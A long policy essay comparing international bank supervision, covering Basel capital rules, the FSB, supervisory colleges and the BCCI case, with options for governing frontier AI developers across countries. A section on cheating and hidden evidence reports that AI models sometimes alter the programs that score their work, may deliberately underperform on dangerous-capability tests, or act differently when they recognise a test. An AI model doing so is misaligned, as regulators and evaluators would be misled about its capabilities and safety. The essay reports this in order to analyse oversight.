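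The delays also show that one large member can have great influence without a formal veto. The Commission acknowledged that Canada and Japan had put the market-risk rules in place by 2024, but it still didn't go ahead because it was watching the countries with many internationally active banks, above all the United States. This problem would probably be worse for an AI board, since so many of the leading developers are American.

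The EU did, however, apply the rest of the package without waiting for the United States, where no rule was imminent, and did so two years before the UK. It delayed the trading rules because, according to the Commission, banks can easily sell trading services across borders, so a bank under stricter rules loses business to one under looser rules. A mortgage lender in Spain faces less competition from one in New York. The UK is a partial exception to this pattern, since it delayed the whole package. If the pattern carries over to AI, governments should find it easier to act alone on local uses, such as a hospital's choice of software, than on the models themselves, which companies sell over the internet to customers almost anywhere.

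Members also have a lot of room to interpret their promises. American regulators based two plans on the 2017 agreement, one in 2023 that raised capital requirements by 16% and one in 2026 that lowered them. The changes aren't quite comparable, because the 2026 plan also includes changes for smaller banks and to a separate surcharge on the largest ones, but the difference is still large. Zaring argues that the 2026 plan is faithful to Basel and that the 2023 plan departed from it, while Barr thinks the United States could adopt Basel III without materially weakening its capital rules.

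One of their disagreements is about the new American plan leaving out the limit on how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Zaring seems to have the stronger argument, because a country complies with the 2017 agreement if it drops the models altogether and uses the standard calculations, and the American plan does this almost completely.

Even so, the EU, the UK and the US are still working from the 2017 agreement nine years later, and the American agencies describe their plan as implementing its final components. A soft-law body can apparently survive long delays as long as its members still want roughly the same thing.

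### The accountability objection

American bankers have a different complaint, that the system has too much influence over American rules. Carney and Benton (2023), in *Basel reforms reveal shortcomings of international standard-setting process*, argue that unelected officials settle American policy abroad. (Carney is Hugh Carney of the American Bankers Association, not Mark Carney.) They point out that Congress reviews treaties and trade agreements but not Basel standards, and that the Committee's negotiations lack the safeguards that American law requires when an agency writes a rule at home. The public can comment on the American version, but they argue that regulators have by then committed themselves to the international text, so the comments are "little more than a formality".

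Carney and Benton worked for the banks that would have had to hold more capital, and they also attacked the content of the rules. But their point about procedure does not depend on that. An official who has spent years negotiating a text will be reluctant to give it up because of a comment letter. They propose that regulators publish a notice before international talks begin, setting out the problem, the options and the likely effects on the American economy, so that Congress and the public can respond while the options are still open.

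They published this in July 2023, a few weeks before the American proposal came out. Opponents then defeated that proposal, so the domestic process was much more than a formality. A defender of the bankers could reply that the defeat mostly removed the American additions, and that the Basel core came back in 2026. On this view, domestic politics decided how strict the rules would be and when they would start, but negotiators in Basel had decided what the rules covered.

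Zaring defended American participation in the Basel process in a letter to the Federal Reserve in June 2026. He has worked on the question for years, including in *The Foreign Affairs of the Federal Reserve* (2019), written with the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown. He argues that the process has improved the oversight of foreign banks to which American firms are exposed and helped American banks compete abroad on equal terms. He also regards such cooperation as ordinary work for a modern agency. American aviation and drug regulators do it too, and Congress has told the drug regulator to "harmonize regulatory requirements" with its foreign counterparts. Another statute requires every federal agency to consider international standards when it writes its own.

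This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that regulators should not negotiate abroad, but it is weaker against the complaint about timing. Congress can approve of cooperation in general and still want to hear about a particular negotiation before it is nearly over. Zaring's letter does not rule out the earlier notice that Carney and Benton want, and it would be fairly easy to build into an AI board from the start.

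The objection would be stronger for AI in one way. Congress gave bank regulators the power to set capital rules, so when they negotiate in Basel they are doing a job that elected politicians assigned them. Many national legislatures have not yet decided who should oversee frontier models or how strictly. Officials who agreed on international standards now would be acting before their legislatures had decided, even if they could not enforce those standards.

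### Who would sit for AI

Governments can easily find AI officials to send to a meeting, but it is harder to find officials who can carry out the decisions made there.

The European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, comes closest to a bank supervisor. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or recall it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so nobody knows yet how readily the Commission will use them. The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy have their own seats at the FSB, but at an AI board they would therefore have little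 direct authority over frontier developers, including Mistral in Paris.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a lot of technical skill but no statutory powers, so it relies on companies' permission to test their models. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in much the same position. It belongs to NIST, the standards agency, and works through voluntary agreements with developers.

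The US government can restrict the sale of AI models, as the export ban on two Anthropic models in June showed. But export controls on technology are normally the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate part of the Commerce Department. So the US officials who know most about what a model can do cannot stop a company from selling it. In bank supervision, by contrast, the examiners who find a problem work for the agency that can order the bank to fix it.

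China's main authority for AI is the Cyberspace Administration. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The agency can order changes or have a service suspended. On paper, this gives it more power before release than the European Commission has. But the assessments give a lot of weight to political content, and the rules do not cover models that are not offered to the Chinese public. China also has a newer AI safety association, a network of research institutions that it presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Beijing might well prefer to send the association, which would be easier for other countries to talk to but could not promise much.

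#### The American states

State laws impose some of the firmest legal duties on American developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

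These laws mostly require disclosure. California and New York will learn about incidents and can penalise a company that hides them, but neither state licenses models before release. New York's law also places its AI oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it knows how to handle confidential information and work with supervisors elsewhere.

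Insurance supervision offers a precedent for including a US state official on an international board. American states supervise most insurance, and their regulators take part in the International Association of Insurance Supervisors alongside federal officials. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but joining a body modelled on the FSB would not require one. The bigger risk is that Congress could override state AI laws, leaving a state representative with nothing to enforce.

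| Authority | What it can do to a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| European AI Office (through the European Commission) | Demand information, evaluate models, order changes, restrict or recall a model, impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models with the company's agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models with the company's agreement |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Require assessment and registration before public release in China; order changes |
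| California (SB 53) | Require a published safety framework and incident reports within 15 days; seek penalties |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Require a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours; seek fines |
| Illinois (SB 315, from 2027) | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

### When a member has no supervisor

If a technology stability board copied the FSB's charter and replaced "financial" with "AI", its members would commit to implement international AI standards. The European Commission could do quite a lot to keep that commitment. The British institute could run the agreed tests on any model it was given and ask the company to fix the problems it found. If the company refused, the standard would have no effect, even though Britain had kept its commitment as far as it could.

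Sharing information would also be difficult. A bank supervisor can discuss a bank's records with foreign supervisors under agreed confidentiality rules. A testing institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and if it passed a worrying result to ten other governments, the company could refuse to cooperate next time. The institute therefore has a reason to withhold the results that the board would most need to see.

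Countries without an AI authority could send a ministry instead. Finance ministries sit on the FSB without supervising banks themselves, and an AI minister could promise to seek new legislation. But the FSB's finance ministries sit alongside colleagues who already have powers, and a government can keep a promise to legislate only if it has the votes. Canada, which is now proposing the board, has itself struggled to set up an authority to send. A bill that would have created an AI and data commissioner died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

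The board could instead admit only countries with a proper AI supervisor, much as the FSB's charter limits eligibility to authorities responsible for financial stability. At present this would exclude the British institute and the American testing body, which hold much of the world's expertise in testing frontier models. A board without the US government would also have little influence over most of the leading AI companies.

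It might be more workable to let countries join at once if they agree to a deadline, perhaps two years, for each to name one authority and give it the legal power to demand test results and incident reports from developers and share them in confidence with the other members. These powers are much narrower than a bank supervisor's, and California and New York already have some of them. They would not let anyone block a release, but they would give members information on which to base their discussions.

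Even full legal powers would not guarantee quick action. The EU had to pass a new law to adopt most of the 2017 Basel package and did so by 2025. American bank regulators already had the powers they needed, but nine years after the agreement they had still not held the final vote.

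## Common standards: bank capital ratios and tests of AI models

American, British and European regulators have spent nine years putting into law rules that mostly adjust one number, a bank's capital ratio. Supervisors have used this ratio since 1988 to compare banks in different countries. AI has several possible equivalents, but none yet works as well.

### How the capital ratio works

Before 1988, countries defined bank capital differently and required different amounts. American and British officials worried that Japanese banks, which operated with less capital, could lend more cheaply and take business from banks under stricter rules. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint measure, which put pressure on the rest of the Basel Committee to accept a common one.

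Capital is mainly the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. The 1988 rules also counted other items, such as long-term debt that is repaid only after deposits. In *Growth and regulation* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, describes protecting deposits as the main reason for regulating banks.

A risk weight is the percentage of an asset that counts towards the requirement. The capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its weighted assets, and the 1988 rules set the minimum at 8%. Here is a simple bank under those rules:

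| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | $100bn | 100% | $100bn |
| Mortgages | $100bn | 50% | $50bn |
| Rich-country government bonds | $100bn | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $300bn | | $150bn |

The bank needs capital equal to 8% of its $150 billion in weighted assets, or $12 billion. Suppose it has $15 billion, a ratio of 10%, and then loses $6 billion on company loans. Its capital falls to $9 billion and its weighted assets to $144 billion, so the ratio falls to 6.25%. Depositors have lost nothing, but the bank has to raise capital or shrink.

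A supervisor in Toronto could compare a bank in Tokyo with one in Paris without studying every loan. The ratio also came largely from accounts that banks already kept and auditors checked. Ratios were only roughly comparable, because countries had some freedom over what counted as capital. Japanese banks, for example, could count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, and much of that capital disappeared when the Tokyo stock market crashed in the early 1990s.

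### Lowering the figure without lowering the risk

All company loans had the same weight in 1988, whether the borrower was a strong multinational or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore replace its safest company loans with riskier ones that paid more interest, and its required capital would stay the same.

The bank could also reduce its capital requirement. Suppose it sells $50 billion of its company loans to a separate company it has set up for the purpose, and puts the cash into government bonds. The new company pays for the loans by borrowing from investors for a few weeks at a time. To reassure those investors, the bank promises to lend to the company if they stop lending. Under the 1988 rules, a promise to lend for no more than a year needed no capital, so banks wrote promises for 364 days and renewed them.

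The bank's weighted assets fall to $100 billion and its required capital to $8 billion. But if the loans go bad, the investors will leave and the bank will have to support the vehicle. Many banks had such arrangements when the crisis began in 2007. Some rescued vehicles they had no legal duty to support. Citigroup did so in December 2007, when it took back $49 billion of assets.

The zero weight for government bonds also caused problems. It applied to most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. South Korea joined in December 1996 and needed an IMF rescue a year later.

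In 2004 a second set of rules, Basel II, tried to fix the crude weights by tying them more closely to risk. It also required some capital for short-term promises to lend. It let large banks estimate risks with their own models, which gave them a new way to reduce the capital they needed, by predicting smaller losses. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%.

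After the crisis, Basel III added the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. A bank must have capital worth at least 3% of its total exposures, using a narrower definition of capital. For the bank in the example, 3% of $300 billion is $9 billion. Selling the loans and buying bonds doesn't reduce this, so the bank can no longer lower its requirement to $8 billion. Its promise to lend would also count as an exposure and raise the requirement slightly.

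The leverage ratio would work badly alone, because a bank could swap government bonds for risky loans without needing more capital. Supervisors therefore apply it alongside the risk-weighted ratio. Some banks got around the leverage ratio too, by shrinking their balance sheets for a few days around each reporting date, and the Committee warned them about it in 2018. The 2017 package limits banks' use of their own models by requiring that the risk-weighted total from those models eventually be at least 72.5% of the total from the standard method.

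Supervisors can also check the ratios against market indicators. Mark Carney (2016), then governor of the Bank of England, agreed in a letter to the economist John Vickers that these were "extremely useful". The indicators the Bank monitors include the cost of insuring against a bank's default and the market value of its shares compared with their value in its accounts. Investors have money at stake, so they sometimes notice trouble before it shows up in the official ratio. An AI company's share price is much less useful for judging whether its models are safe, because a dangerous model may also be profitable.

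Supervisors also use stress tests, which estimate what would happen to a bank in a severe recession. Benjamin, in *The future of stress testing*, recalls working on the American tests of 2009 and credits them with helping to stem the crisis, because the authorities published evidence about the banks and then made weak ones raise capital. Europe's experience was worse. Ireland's two largest banks passed the European test in July 2010, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

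### What could play this part for AI

Four measures come up most often. Governments already use some of them in law.

| Measure | What it measures | Who can verify it | How a company could game it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train a model | Auditors with access to computing records | Leave out some stages of training, or train on a larger model's answers | Better methods need fewer calculations |
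| Dangerous-capability tests | What a model can do in areas such as hacking and biology | Testers with full access to the model | Train on the test questions, or submit a weaker version | Models reach the top of the scale |
| Security levels | How strong an attacker the company could stop from stealing a model | Auditors and hired hackers | Restrict what the hackers may attack | Attackers improve |
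| Published safety frameworks | What a company promises to do | Anyone can read the promises; checking conduct takes inside access | Write vague promises, or loosen them later | New risks fall outside the text |

Training compute looks most like a bank ratio because it is a single number that companies can calculate from their own records. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which no model had used at that point, according to Lawfare. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law uses the same figure, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

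Compute measures only what went into a model. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years, and a company could build it without reaching the American threshold. Compute is therefore better for deciding which companies to examine than for deciding whether a model is safe. A bank's total assets have a similar use.

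Security levels would be fairly familiar to bank supervisors. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five of them in 2024, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. Bailey wrote in July 2026 that the Bank of England makes banks prove they can cope with cyberattacks "through stress tests and penetration testing", according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*. In penetration testing, hired hackers try to break in. AI companies could face the same requirement. But good security only protects a model from theft. It doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the model, and it is irrelevant once a company has published the weights.

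Published safety frameworks are more like banks' own risk models. METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, made an early comparison of three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three planned tests of dangerous abilities and set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Under such a policy, the company sets the threshold for danger, usually runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. The company can also rewrite the policy, sometimes for good reasons, since knowledge of the risks improves. AI companies will probably disagree about what counts as dangerous at least as much as the 32 banks disagreed about identical loans.

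That leaves tests of the models themselves, which come closest to measuring what governments care about.

### How well tests measure models

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take only minutes.

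This is an improvement on a percentage score because people can understand hours, but the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. GPT-5's earlier estimate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a rule that applied from three hours would have covered it only under the new tasks.

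Governments could avoid such jumps by fixing the list of tasks in advance, but then companies could train on them and models would soon outgrow them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the recent trend continued, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold during two years of negotiations over a standard.

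Harder tests are also expensive, because they require timing people on the same tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. A government can afford that, but it may find it harder to recruit specialists, who have other work, and to repeat the exercise every few months.

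The time horizon also leaves out a lot. METR's November update included work that requires judgement, and models did much worse on it. The models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A government that looked only at the time horizon could overestimate a model's ability to do research alone or miss a dangerous skill that the tasks did not cover.

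A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI has no scale on which each additional unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but a rise from 40% to 50% might be trivial or might be the point at which the model becomes dangerous. The capital ratio partly shares this problem, since a bank at 12% isn't exactly twice as safe as a bank at 6%. But the first bank does have twice as much capital for each dollar of risk-weighted assets, so supervisors at least know what the ratio measures.

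#### Cheating and hidden evidence

Banks game their capital ratios, but tests of AI models have a different problem, because the model itself can sometimes cheat without anyone at the company wanting it to, for instance by altering the program that scores its work. Such cheating makes the model look more capable than it is. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before release. Another METR review judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

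For safety, the worse error is to make a model look safer than it is. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. METR used another AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and prepared the model also made METR more confident. Bank supervisors also rely on what banks report, but they can send in examiners to check, and misleading those examiners is often a crime.

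Even an evaluator with unusually good access may be unable to show its evidence to others. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might have helped other developers (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR had kept the right to disclose which findings depended on redacted material. That helps, but a foreign government reading the assessment would still mostly have to trust METR. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses the same problem, now that leading companies have promised outside evaluators more access.

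Tests of AI models are better at establishing particular dangers than at producing one number for every model or proving that a model is safe. For example, if a tester shows that a model can break into software that banks use, the banks need to fix the software, whatever score the model got.

### The institutes' joint tests

Governments have tried to make their tests comparable through the international network of AI safety institutes, which ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

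In the first joint test, several members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in different languages. They used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and documented their methods so that they could work out how differences in method had affected the results. They focused much more on how to test together than on how the model performed.

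The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and six other members took part, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, and had both people and an AI model judge the answers. Both the safeguards and the AI judge's reliability varied across languages. If American or British officials tested a model on their own and only in English, they could therefore miss a weakness that affects users in Kenya.

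The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots because the result can depend on how many attempts the tester allows, which tools the agent gets and how long it may run. Two institutes could therefore run the same cybersecurity task on the same model and disagree about whether it can carry out the attack.

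The exercises exposed few open disputes about whether a particular model was dangerous, probably because the institutes had set out to study methods. The political differences are larger. The United States is not among the nine participants that Britain's AI Security Institute names for the third exercise, or on the Australian list for the second. The London newspaper City AM has reported that the White House told AI companies to hold models back from the British institute. Common methods will have limited value if the institutes cannot get the newest models to test.

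The network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul where members also discussed open problems in evaluating agents (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance took 20 months, far less than the Basel Committee needed for its first capital standard, but it was much easier to agree on because it covers how to test and doesn't set a pass mark.

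### Testing before rules

In an article of 30 September 2026, Bailey called rigorous testing of AI models, both before and after deployment, "a sensible starting point" for governments. He warned that the most advanced models were improving themselves, and that without effective means of intervention this resembled "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". He thought a more formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but was not the right place to start, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*.

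Bailey had argued in July that models can now find weaknesses in software that banks everywhere use, and that no country can isolate itself from systems that cross borders. He therefore wanted countries to coordinate their tests before a model is widely released, with public authorities going first and operators of critical infrastructure following.

Starting with tests has an advantage, since rules written before anyone can measure the danger may well be wrong, and the time horizon shows how quickly a threshold could become obsolete. But a company can decline a voluntary test. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for a mandatory American review of frontier models before release, partly because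 the government's unpredictable decisions about individual models have undermined trust.

Governments can also make rules about process while the measurements are still poor, and banking has many such rules. In 2023 Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, issued principles for managing the risk that a bank's models are wrong. They apply to any technology, and the supervisor designed them with AI in mind, according to TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans*. A bank must keep a list of its models, rank them by importance, make a senior executive responsible and have people who did not build a model check it. The principles set no maximum error rate, but a supervisor can still tell a bank that its checks are inadequate.

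A process standard for frontier AI could require a company to have outsiders test each new model before release, give these testers enough time and access, publish how the tests worked and report serious incidents afterwards. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) covers two existing testing standards that could form part of it: STREAM, on what companies should disclose about their evaluations, and AEF-1, on the independence and access of outside evaluators. The first rule could be that companies must allow the tests Bailey describes, so those tests need not come before all rules.

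Process standards sometimes fail. In January 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way to measure the risk of a trading portfolio in London. The new method roughly halved the reported risk, and the bank later found that it relied on error-prone spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The reviewers had not looked closely enough at the method, and supervisors did not catch the problem in time.

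An AI board could probably agree on a process standard much sooner than on a danger threshold, because its members would not first have to agree on how dangerous the models are. But the results would be less comparable. Two governments could follow the standard, test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether the company should release it.

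## Supervising one company in many countries

When a bank operates in several countries, its home supervisor oversees the entire group, and each host supervisor oversees the part in its own country. AI has no such arrangement yet. A company in California can release a model that people in a hundred countries start using the same day, and no authority has an agreed duty to warn the others if something is wrong with it.

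### Home and host supervisors

The home supervisor's main task is consolidated supervision, which means adding up a group's risks across all the countries where it operates. Suppose a bank's offices in London, New York and Singapore each lend $2 billion to the same property company. Each host country's supervisor sees a large but bearable loan, and only the home supervisor, by adding the loans together, sees that the bank has $6 billion at risk if that one company fails.

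A host supervisor has more power over a subsidiary, which is a separate company with its own capital, than over a branch, which is legally part of the foreign bank. Under the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, a host supervisor may require a subsidiary to hold extra capital if its failure would badly damage the local economy. The host should talk to the home supervisor first, because the extra capital may leave less capital to protect the parent bank.

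The Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) sets out what a bank's home and host supervisors should do for each other. The host can expect information about the bank's local office, how the home supervisor works and, as far as possible, any significant problem at head office. If the home supervisor has reason to doubt the integrity of the local operation, it should tell the host immediately. The host should answer the home supervisor's questions freely. Home inspectors may visit the bank's foreign offices after telling the host what they want to examine, and the host's staff may go with them.

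Much of this information could start a run on the bank if it leaked. Supervisors therefore sign memoranda of understanding, usually between two authorities, on what they will share, how they will keep it secret and how they may use it. These documents may not be legally binding. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), an authority should consider whether the other country's law protects secrets as well as its own does, and whether the other authority can protect them in practice.

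### Colleges and crisis management groups

A large bank operates in too many countries for its supervisors to deal with one another only in pairs. The supervisor in its home country therefore runs a supervisory college, a standing group of the bank's supervisors that meets, talks by video and exchanges documents through secure websites. The home supervisor chooses the members and coordinates the agenda. The college generally makes no decisions, so each supervisor keeps its existing powers.

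The Basel Committee warns that larger supervisory colleges can share information less effectively. Some banks therefore have a small core college, which discusses sensitive matters such as capital plans, and a wider one, which receives more general information. A host supervisor may be only in the wider college even if the bank dominates its country's economy. Home supervisors should consider the bank's importance to the host country, but they decide who joins the core college. According to the Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), information sharing and joint risk assessment were still among the main difficulties in 2015.

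Each of the most important banks also has a crisis management group, in which supervisors and other authorities plan for the bank's failure, including which services must keep running and how to wind up the rest. The home supervisor decides when a troubled bank should pass from the college to this group, and the Committee acknowledges that the right moment is not always clear.

The plan does not bind the home country either. Credit Suisse had a crisis management group, which included American and British authorities and had spent years preparing for the bank's failure. When customers pulled out their money in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged a takeover by UBS over a weekend.

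### BCCI, the bank without a home supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in 72 countries, according to Ledger Insights' *Comptroller sees crypto regulatory lessons in failure of BCCI Bank*. The Independent reported that the bank's controlling owners were in Abu Dhabi, its legal seats in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London.

Neither Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands nor Britain supervised the whole BCCI group. Luxembourg's authorities did not because BCCI did little of its banking there. The Cayman Islands attracted banks by leaving them alone. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of the other two. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the affair, attributes this arrangement to BCCI itself. Until 1987 the bank also divided its audit between two firms, so no auditor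 saw all the accounts. BCCI could hide a bad loan from one supervisor by moving it to an office that another supervisor was supposed to watch.

Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland set up a college for BCCI in 1988, and others joined later. They pressed for a simpler structure, but none of them had both the duty and the power to examine the entire group, and the fraud went on for another three years. Authorities in several countries closed the bank on 5 July 1991. It owed creditors more than £10 billion (Leighton, *Rounding up the black sheep*). The British government called the affair "a fraud unparalleled both in scale and cunning" (Hansard, 1992).

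According to a BIS paper on liquidating multinational banks, American law gives creditors of a foreign bank's US branch first claim on the bank's American assets, while Luxembourg and Britain treat the bank as a single entity. After the closure, depositors' chances of recovering their money therefore depended partly on which branch held their account.

The minimum standards that the Basel Committee adopted in 1992 require a capable home supervisor to oversee every international bank as a group, and home and host supervisors to agree before the bank opens in a new country. A host that finds the home supervisor inadequate may restrict the bank or keep it out. Hong Kong drafted a checklist for this judgement, *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, which included whether the home supervisor had the legal power to collect information from the group and pass it to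 hosts.

The same gap in supervision can recur when a new kind of company appears. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, compared BCCI with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Ledger Insights reported that neither had a home regulator with a view of the whole firm. Most frontier AI developers also lack such a regulator today.

### How supervisors pick the most important banks

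Every November the FSB publishes a list of global systemically important banks, the ones whose failure would do the most damage across borders. The Basel Committee's scoring method deliberately measures the damage and ignores how likely the failure is. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, it gives 20% of the weight to each of five categories:

- size
- cross-border activity
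- interconnectedness, or how much the bank lends to, and borrows from, other financial firms
- substitutability, or how hard it would be for other banks to take over services such as payments
- complexity, for example the amount of derivatives it holds

In each category, the Committee works out the bank's share of the total for a large sample of the world's biggest banks. One percentage point is worth 100 basis points. Here is an invented bank:

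| Category | Share of the total | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | 2% | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | 4% | 400 |
| Substitutability | 1% | 100 |
| Complexity | 5% | 500 |
| Average | 3% | 300 |

A bank needs 130 points to get onto the list, though supervisors can add one with a lower score. Listed banks are sorted into buckets that determine how much extra capital they need, and the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the current thresholds. With 300 points, the invented bank falls into bucket 2 and has to hold extra shareholders' capital worth 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or $15 billion if those assets are $1 trillion. If its share in the complexity category rose from 5% to 6.5%, its score would reach 330, just enough for bucket 3, and it would need another $5 billion, which gives it a reason to stay simple.

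The latest list, dated 25 November 2026, has 29 banks. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down one.

| Bucket | Score | Capital surcharge | Banks in 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 | |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 | BNP Paribas, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
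| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 | Bank of China, China Construction Bank |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 | Mitsubishi UFJ, Bank of Communications |

Banks on the list must also issue extra debt that can absorb losses, plan for their own failure and meet stricter expectations for risk management, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

Supervisors can argue for changing a bank's result, but a home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. The Committee says this is because it sets minimum standards. The rule also makes it harder for countries to be lenient with their own banks or harsh with foreign ones. An AI board would probably need a similar rule.

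### An illustration: one AI developer, a hundred countries

This hypothetical example shows how this design might work for AI, though no government has proposed it. A frontier developer has its headquarters in one country and users in a hundred. We assume for now that the home country has an AI supervisor with legal powers, although most countries do not.

The lead supervisor should be the one in the country where the company's managers decide what to train and when to release it. The case of BCCI shows why the place of registration is a poor guide. That supervisor would need to see the whole company, including its data centres abroad and any models it uses internally but has not released. It would test new models, check that nobody can easily steal them, and order changes or a delay if necessary.

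A bank usually has an office in each country where it takes deposits, so the local supervisor has somebody to question. An AI company can serve a country over the internet without having an office there. Host countries could require the company to appoint a local legal representative, as the EU's AI Act already does for most foreign developers of general-purpose models. Otherwise their supervisors would have to go through the supervisor in the company's home country.

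A host supervisor could ask the home supervisor which tests it had run, what the results were, and whether anyone had stolen the model or got around its safeguards. It could also request tests that matter locally, such as one in Kiswahili for Kenya. It wouldn't normally need the model's weights or training details, just as a host country's banking rules may keep individual customers' details from foreign inspectors. A home supervisor that refused a request should have to give its reasons in writing.

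A hundred host supervisors cannot have a frank discussion, so the college might have a core of about ten. The home supervisor should not choose its members only by how much revenue their countries provide, because a small country might provide 0.1% of the company's revenue and still run most of its public services on the company's model.

#### What would make a developer systemically important

The five bank categories translate fairly well:

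| Bank category | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Size | Share of all use of frontier models |
| Cross-border activity | Share of all use outside developers' home countries |
| Interconnectedness | Share of the banks, hospitals and utilities that rely on AI, including through other companies' software |
| Substitutability | Share of essential users who could not switch within a week |
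| Complexity | Share of the products and agents that other companies have built on frontier models |

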